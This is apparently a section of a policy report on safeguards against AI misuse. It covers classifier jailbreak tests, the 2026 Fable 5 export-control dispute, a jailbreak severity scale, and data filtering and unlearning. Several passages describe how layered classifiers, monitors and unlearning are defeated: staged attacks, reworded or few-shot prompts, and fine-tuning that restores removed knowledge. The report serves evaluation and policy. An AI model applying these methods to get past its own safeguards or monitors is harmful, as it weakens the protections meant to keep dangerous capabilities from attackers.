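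Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stronger protections in 2025, including real-time monitoring, because their tests could not rule out that new models would help create biological weapons. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 nevertheless put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro far behind the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, all from known classes of attack for which defences already exist. The results don't show which layer failed, but they show that an official learns little from being told that a developer has monitoring.

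### How layers fail together

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks designed to defeat several layers of safeguards. The team, from FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, built an open-source pipeline with one classifier on the request and another on the answer. Ordinary attacks succeeded 0% of the time on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. A staged attack that took the separate layers into account succeeded 71% of the time, even though the attackers could not see inside the pipeline. When they had no access to the target and prepared the attack elsewhere, it still succeeded 33% of the time.

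The pipeline was a research system, and a company can add account bans, human review and rapid fixes. But testing it with a fixed set of ordinary jailbreaks would have produced only the 0% result.

Screening layers help more when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked thousands of jailbreak attempts, and found that the probe's rankings matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' rankings matched each other. Combining the probe with one separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. A likely reason is that the probe reads the main model's own activations, while a separate classifier has to process the text independently. The AI Security Institute notes that a separate monitor weaker than the main model may be unable to interpret a language or code that the attacker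 and the main model share. This gap can widen when a developer upgrades the main model but keeps the old monitor.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

In its main published comparison, the AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak. The institute links such progress to extra layers such as Anthropic's classifiers, along with safety training and faster repair of jailbreaks. It expects a novice would need far longer than an expert. But by the time of the report, which covers models up to October 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

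A classifier makes a model take hours longer to break only on the subjects it was built to cover. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. General capability accounts for little of a model's resistance to attack. In the institute's comparison, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

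The institute has also broken cybersecurity safeguards within a working day. The Decoder reports that it took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that every round of the institute's pre-launch tests of GPT-5.6 produced universal cyber jailbreaks, some of them developed within hours.

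Seven hours is a serious obstacle for somebody acting on impulse but a minor one for a funded group. It also can't be compared directly with the 30 hours in Anthropic's bounty programme, because the attackers, systems and definitions of success differed.

### What a developer can claim for classifiers

For a hosted model, the evidence supports a claim of roughly this form: a specified type of attacker needs at least N expert hours to find a jailbreak that gets the model to answer most questions on the restricted subject, while the filter interrupts no more than X% of general traffic and Y% of legitimate work in that field. N can be much higher than with refusal training alone. The claim holds only for the subjects in the constitution and for one version of the classifiers, their thresholds and the main model.

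To test it, the developer should put the classifiers in front of a helpful-only version of the model, so that the model's own refusals can't hide a weak filter. Testers should know the design, as Anthropic's participants did, and attack the layers separately and together. They should then repeat the attacks on the service customers use, to catch faults like the 128-token leak. To measure false alarms, they should run the same version at the same thresholds on ordinary traffic and on questions from working biologists, chemists or security staff, and count fallbacks as well as refusals.

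The claim no longer holds once the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave out a separate classifier. The same applies to a probe, even though it reads the model's own activations, because the person running the model decides whether to calculate the score and whether to act on it.

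## The 2026 demand that Fable 5's safeguards be impossible to bypass

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's most capable models offline after researchers found a way past one model's safeguards. The government published no rule that safeguards must be impossible to bypass, but developers face that rule in practice if one narrow bypass is enough to take a model off the market. Axios' *They screwed us* reported that one option for ending the dispute was to make sure nobody can jailbreak Anthropic's models, but that this may be impossible.

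### From release to shutdown in four days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore give the public some of the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

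On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

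The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. The Commerce Department had long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

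One of the letter's two legal grounds was the risk that foreign military intelligence services could obtain the models. An order on that basis restricts who may use a model and doesn't have to specify how strong the safeguards must be. The department did not publish the order or its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the department to explain the threat and what Anthropic would have to do to remove it.

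### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered.

Officials said Anthropic had been reckless. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first denied that Amazon's finding was a real issue, and that the government would never have imposed export controls if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reports that he denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's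 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the issue. In a 12 June statement quoted by Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreaks disclosed to it as benign or minor. It then ran the same tasks on other models. Weaker ones, such as GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, also found the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, and Anthropic names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had got through only on probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a safety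 margin.

The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also get a model to find harder flaws. Trying the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find would test this directly. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report such a test, although the company spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. The claim that the bypass opened the model's "full" abilities has even less public support. Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, calls the decision odd because the capabilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

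Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. "It's not a jailbreak", she wrote in a post quoted in *It's not a jailbreak* (Ma, 2026), because she thought the researchers had used the model for work that defenders need. Whether she is right depends on the definition. Anthropic defines a jailbreak as a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and the researchers' technique did, because the classifiers were set to block the behaviour. If only harmful results count, it probably wasn't a jailbreak. Anyone writing a rule against all bypasses would have to choose between these definitions.

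Other experts criticised how the government had acted. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might keep more models in-house and become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with officials. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but wrote that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

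### Why no test can confirm that a bypass is impossible

Anthropic objected that the government's standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an interest in saying so, but the AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it had tested by October 2025, which supports the objection.

There is also a theoretical argument that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof of this published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards institute NIST. Vassilev extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems in mathematics, to AI guardrails. The result concerns whether a bypass exists, but an official also needs to know how long an attacker would take to find it and what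 it would let them do.

Testing can't confirm that Fable 5's safeguards are impossible to bypass, though a single successful bypass would disprove it. Even if three million independent attempts all failed, that would support only a success rate below one in a million.

Some of the officials' complaints point to more practical demands. If the government would have accepted either a fix or a pause in access, it wanted a fast response, and a regulator can measure response time in hours. Another official told Axios that models at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration so it could make sure the government's national security systems were hardened enough. That requirement governs when a model is released, and even a perfect jailbreak test wouldn't satisfy it.

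### What the government accepted

On 26 June the government allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often, but Anthropic did not say by how much.

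The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose bypass had led to the shutdown, were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account is this report's only source for that verdict, and it doesn't specify how many people attacked the system, for how long or how often they succeeded. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributes only the general verdict to CAISI.

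Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

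Anthropic's own commitments go further. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give government partners early access to test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It will also quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing and provide computing power for government research. It has opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes to pressure from the shutdown.

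So the government accepted a model that people could still jailbreak. But the published terms set no minimum standard for the safeguards, so Anthropic can't tell from them which future bypass would lead the government to reimpose the controls.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's answer to this problem is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early draft at the start of July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four criteria:

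- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
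- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public method gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Assessors start with capability gain. If it is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and stop. Otherwise they add up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. They cannot lower this level, but they may raise it if the jailbreak has produced a dangerous flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

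Anthropic uses the Log4Shell vulnerability to show how a rating can change over time. A model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. Every scanner now detects it, so a model that finds it gives attackers nothing new and the rating falls to CJS-0.

The table scores two invented jailbreaks.

| | Minor bypass | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
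| What happens | A customer gets the model to find a textbook flaw that free scanners also find | A prompt posted on a public forum gets the model to produce expert-level attacks on many kinds of software |
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | Full marks |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Full marks, as it works on the first try |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Full marks |
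| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

These ratings match Anthropic's own examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a public prompt disabling safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless database attack from common tutorials gets CJS-0. The minor bypass would stay at CJS-0 even if millions of people knew about it.

The universal jailbreak would get a lower total if a specialist had found it after months of work and told only Anthropic. Its discoverability score would then be 0, although assessors could still raise the final level. The total could jump if somebody later posted the prompt online. Counting discoverability makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But a regulator using the scale as a condition for release should score every jailbreak as if it were already public, because the developer can't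 guarantee that it will stay secret.

### Criticism, rival scales and a November proposal

Amazon's finding would get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the shutdown, so this rating wouldn't independently vindicate the company. Resilient Cyber argues more broadly that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors who score their own flaws. It would prefer an organisation such as OWASP to run the scale. OWASP is a security nonprofit that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and the newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

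Resilient Cyber also draws lessons from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. CVSS gave the industry a common way to rate flaws, but organisations came to treat the score as a measure of risk. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for US federal agencies with a broader decision method. Jailbreak scores could have the same weakness if they leave out where the model is running, because the same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

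Because the four scores are added together, a well-known, easy jailbreak that gives attackers only a slight advantage could get the same total as an obscure one that gives them a large advantage. Assessors can raise the second jailbreak's rating but can't lower the first's. The rating then depends on their judgement, and so far the developer has made the assessments.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead rates jailbreak tactics from 0 to 10 and checks answers for listed kinds of dangerous content. In the weapons test it describes, 0DIN accepts a jailbreak for a bounty if the answer scores at least 70%. Such a test is easier to repeat than an expert's judgment of capability gain, but an answer could score well with information already in a library.

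On 10 November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that its criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four. A shared industry scale would reduce the risk that every company invents its own, but developers would still be rating their own products. The scale is still a proposal, and no regulator is known to have tied a release decision to it or Anthropic's.

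### "Cannot be bypassed" as a six-part requirement

The next table compares what Anthropic announced on 30 June with a testable version of the demand. The figures in the last column are invented.

| | Anthropic's announcement | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked behaviour | The behaviour in Amazon's report | Finding vulnerabilities that no model on a dated list can find, or writing working exploits for them |
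| Attacker | Someone who uses the reported technique | Ten separate teams of three people skilled in jailbreaking and security, each with four weeks, $25,000 and knowledge of how the classifiers work |
| Pass mark | Over 99% of cases blocked | No team finds a jailbreak that works on more than half of 40 secret tasks |
| Over-refusal | More false alarms, with no figure | At most 0.5% of ordinary coding requests and 5% of routine defensive security requests |
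| Period of validity | None | Six months, or until the model or its classifiers change; ends early if a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher goes unfixed for 72 hours |
| Evidence | Anthropic's statement, including its account of CAISI's verdict | CAISI publishes its methods and results and keeps a log of every attempt |

The 72-hour limit addresses the officials' complaint that Anthropic was slow to respond. The pass mark is demanding, but even if all ten teams fail, the result shows only that, at 95% confidence, fewer than about 26% of such teams would succeed. Officials who find this too weak for a Mythos-class model can ask for more teams.

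Anthropic's 99% figure is much narrower in scope. It indicates that someone who copies the method in Amazon's report will usually fail, which is useful to know because copying takes far less skill than inventing a new jailbreak. But Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested or how much they differed. An attacker who kept trying might eventually get through, although Anthropic says that what occasionally gets past the classifier isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. Johnson gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean the classifier misses a tenth as many cases as at 99%, but Anthropic announced only "over 99%".

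Anthropic also trained the new classifier specifically to block this behaviour, so a high score against the technique is unsurprising. The score doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a technique it wasn't trained on, or a version of Amazon's method reworked to get past it. The July test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which Fable 5 withstood, is better evidence on this point because the attackers could search for new jailbreaks.

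## Removing dangerous knowledge by data filtering and unlearning

Refusal training and classifiers leave dangerous knowledge in the model's weights. A developer can also try to keep that knowledge out or remove it. Data filtering takes dangerous texts out of the training data, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose something it has already learned.

Either method could count as "stronger than guardrails", because a jailbreak can only draw out what a model is able to do. If a helpful-only version still can't explain how to enhance a pathogen, an attacker gains little by getting past the normal version's refusals. The protection also remains when somebody downloads the weights. But a model that fails to answer may have lost the knowledge or only the ability to retrieve it, and a tester can't tell which just by asking questions.

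### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a complete filter for biological weapons. Their starting point was a benchmark called WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced. Its biology part asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself, such as which viral vectors carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. It comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects. The filter works as follows:

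1. A language model reads the WMDP documents and lists their key terms, which become a blocklist.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which covers about 92% of the data.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
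4. The developer discards documents that score above a threshold and fills the gap with other text, so that the amount of training stays the same.
5. The developer trains the model from scratch on what is left.

The word search takes little computation and means the classifier doesn't have to be run on most of the text, so the classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model did.

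For the main part of training, which covered 500 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist and discarded every document it caught, or 8.42% of the total. In the final stage, which covered 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, they compared the blocklist alone with the blocklist plus the classifier. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of those documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. The classifier therefore labeled nearly half of the documents the blocklist caught in this stage as harmless.

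### The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and stopped once the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. That score overstates the model's knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore also tested the models on 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and on 1,076 questions for which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. On those 1,076 questions, the filtered models did no better than chance.

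O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP documents for two full passes, or about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations when it starts to use harmful knowledge, quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

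The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. At an assumed rent of EUR 4 per processor-hour, that is less than EUR 140, so an attacker with EUR 10,000 could run it for about 70 times as long. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to obtain. This is plausible for secret or unwritten know-how, but less so for published science, because an attacker could run a similar filter over public web text and keep the documents it rejects.

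The study found no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove, so the results don't show how much less useful the model would be to a virologist.

Filtering seems to work much better on facts than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge, whereas a technical fact comes from a few documents that a filter can find. They also tried teaching a model false biology, rather than only withholding the real facts, but this often increased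 its score on the dangerous questions.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic tried the same approach on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate in a test on artificial examples, but running it over the whole training set would have cost too much. Anthropic instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was nearly as accurate.

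Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

If the models guess at random whenever they don't know an answer, the unfiltered model knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%. The drop is well outside the margin of error, but the unfiltered model knew little, and the filtered model still knew two-thirds as much. A company could advertise this result as "33% less dangerous knowledge", though raw accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

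The experiment also showed why developers need to test a filter by training a model on the filtered data. When Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which the classifier had scored well. A developer's report that its classifier catches 95% of harmful documents is therefore poor evidence of what the model will know. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back.

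Developers have said little about the filters on their commercial models. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its August 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues list several developers that mention such filtering, but note that none gives precise details of what it removed, how, or how well this worked. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies keep quiet because of competition and copyright risks. Neither reason would prevent a developer from showing the details to a regulator in confidence.

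### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave more detail in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. The company had removed cyberattack material before release, and it published a comparison with a version trained without the removal. Moonshot did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

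The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. As Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
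|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, and the removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Maier writes that Moonshot had traced the growth in hacking skill to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, but most of the growth remained when it took out both. The most likely explanation is that anyone who can read unfamiliar code, form a theory about it and test the theory can do much of what an attacker does. Moonshot deliberately kept its general coding tasks because customers pay for coding ability. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which strong coding skills are useful for both legitimate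 work and attacks.

There are two other possible explanations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the company did not retrain from scratch on filtered data, and whatever K3 had learned about hacking was still there. The test may also have been too easy to show the full effect. Without the removal, the model solved 90.5% of tasks, which left little room to distinguish it from a slightly weaker one. Even so, the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

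Whether the removal succeeded depends on the standard. By Moonshot's own numbers, it moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, which fits the aim of not extending the frontier. An official who wanted a model that can't help with cyberattacks would consider it a failure, because 81% is far above K3's score a few months earlier. Someone who fine-tunes the released weights on security exercises might recover some of the missing 9.5 points. All these scores come from Moonshot's internal test, but NIST has published a result for K3, 32% on ExploitBench. Running K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would give officials an outside measure of the increase from K3.

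### Unlearning with RMU

Filtering has to happen before training, and a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model may not want to pay for a new one. Unlearning is meant for that situation. Li and colleagues introduced a well-known method along with WMDP, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) on two collections of text, a "forget" set about the dangerous subject and a "retain" set of ordinary material. Training reduces the following quantity, given here in slightly simplified notation from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024):

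loss = E_forget[ (1/L) Σ ‖M(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_retain[ (1/L) Σ ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² ]

- E_forget and E_retain are averages over the texts in the forget set and the retain set.
- L is the number of tokens in a text, t is one of those tokens, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- M(t) is the list of activations that the model being trained computes for token t. M₀(t) is the list that the original model computes for it.
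- u is a list of random numbers, scaled to have length 1, that stays the same throughout training.
- c sets how large the random target c·u is.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists, found by subtracting them number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up.
- α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

The first half of the formula pulls the model's activations on dangerous text towards meaningless noise. The second half penalises any change on ordinary text. Suppose each list has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A dangerous token with activations (3, 4) adds 9 + 16 = 25 to the loss until training moves it closer to the target. If a harmless token drifts from (2, 5) to (2, 4), it adds 1 × α. With α at 100, that small drift adds four times as much to the loss as the unchanged dangerous token, so training strongly favours keeping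 the model useful. Circuit breakers are similar, but push activations away from their original pattern instead of towards a fixed random one.

Choosing c takes care because activations differ in size between models and layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, AdapRMU, that sets c from the size of the activations on the forget text.

The formula only requires the activations to look like noise when the model processes a certain kind of text. A model can meet this requirement without deleting any facts, by learning to recognise the subject and then distorting its own activations. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* found similar behaviour in models trained with RMU. They react strongly to keywords, and once they detect a hazardous concept, they distort the activations for every later token in the prompt.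 A harmless question that mentions a pathogen could trigger the same distortion.

If recognition triggers the scrambling, an attacker can try to avoid recognition. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and another method, LLMU. Simply rewording a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten subject more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all the original performance. Both methods also noticeably reduced the models' general abilities, LLMU more than RMU.

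### Relearning tests

The obvious test for hidden knowledge is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forbidden subject and measure how quickly its scores recover. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can be enough to reverse unlearning. But recovery may not show that the knowledge was still there, because fine-tuning could teach any model the subject.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this objection. They took facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of various historical events. They made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths and asked about the remaining fifth. Learning when one treaty was signed doesn't help a model work out when an unrelated organisation was founded, so if it can answer the second question after the retraining,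 the answer must have been in its weights all along.

They also give a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had truly removed the date, the model's final weights would not differ in any predictable way. In mathematical terms, the weights after unlearning and the correct answer share no information. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a recovery rate:

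recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

After retraining the model on only 628 facts, the attack recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy on other facts. This held for RMU and the two other methods tested, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The result covers facts from the model's original training, and versions of each method that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning were harder to recover, so a developer who tests unlearning on recently added facts may overestimate how well it works.

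A model that has lost all the relevant knowledge will still have a recovery rate above zero, because it can guess. On questions with four options, if the original model scores 70% (an invented figure), pure guessing gives a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 70, or 36%. An official who expected complete removal to give a rate of zero would misread that result. A recovery rate of 88% is still far too high to be explained by guessing.

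### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

If dangerous knowledge survives in a model's weights after unlearning, a developer can try distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". The unlearned teacher's outputs should no longer contain the dangerous knowledge, so a student that starts with fresh weights has no hidden copy to recover. This turns unlearning into a kind of data filtering, with the unlearned teacher producing the clean data.

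Lee and colleagues tried distillation on filtered data in 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee's proof of concept also suppressed knowledge in a way that withstood fine-tuning. But the student models had at most 500 million parameters, and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps, a twentieth as long as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The idea is sound, but these results are weak evidence that it would work on a model thousands of times larger.

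Distillation also lacks much of unlearning's appeal, because the developer has to train another model. It may still be the better choice when nobody knows which documents the original model learned the dangerous skill from. But the student learns from the teacher's outputs, so a teacher that still answers reworded questions about the skill could pass the knowledge on.

### Knowledge supplied from outside

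A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this, because circuit breakers interfere with the use of dangerous material wherever it comes from. No combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

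This matters more now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That is a fair point about a single fact in a single paper. But a capable model might still help a novice by finding forty papers, noticing which ones contradict each other and explaining the technique in simple terms. Filtering would not remove that ability, because it comes from general skill, much as Kimi's coding ability does.

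### What legitimate users lose

Filtering can easily conflict with the Code's aim, in recital (f), of protecting beneficial biomedical work, because a paper on how a virus spreads can inform both a vaccine and a weapon. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology. At their chosen threshold the loss was not significant, but two-thirds of the dangerous knowledge remained.

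A finer filter might improve the trade-off between removing dangerous knowledge and preserving harmless knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, including any harmless pages in them. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, filters individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, this multiplied the computing power needed to learn medicine by about 7,000 while preserving abilities in related fields. Token filtering balanced removal and preservation better than document filtering.

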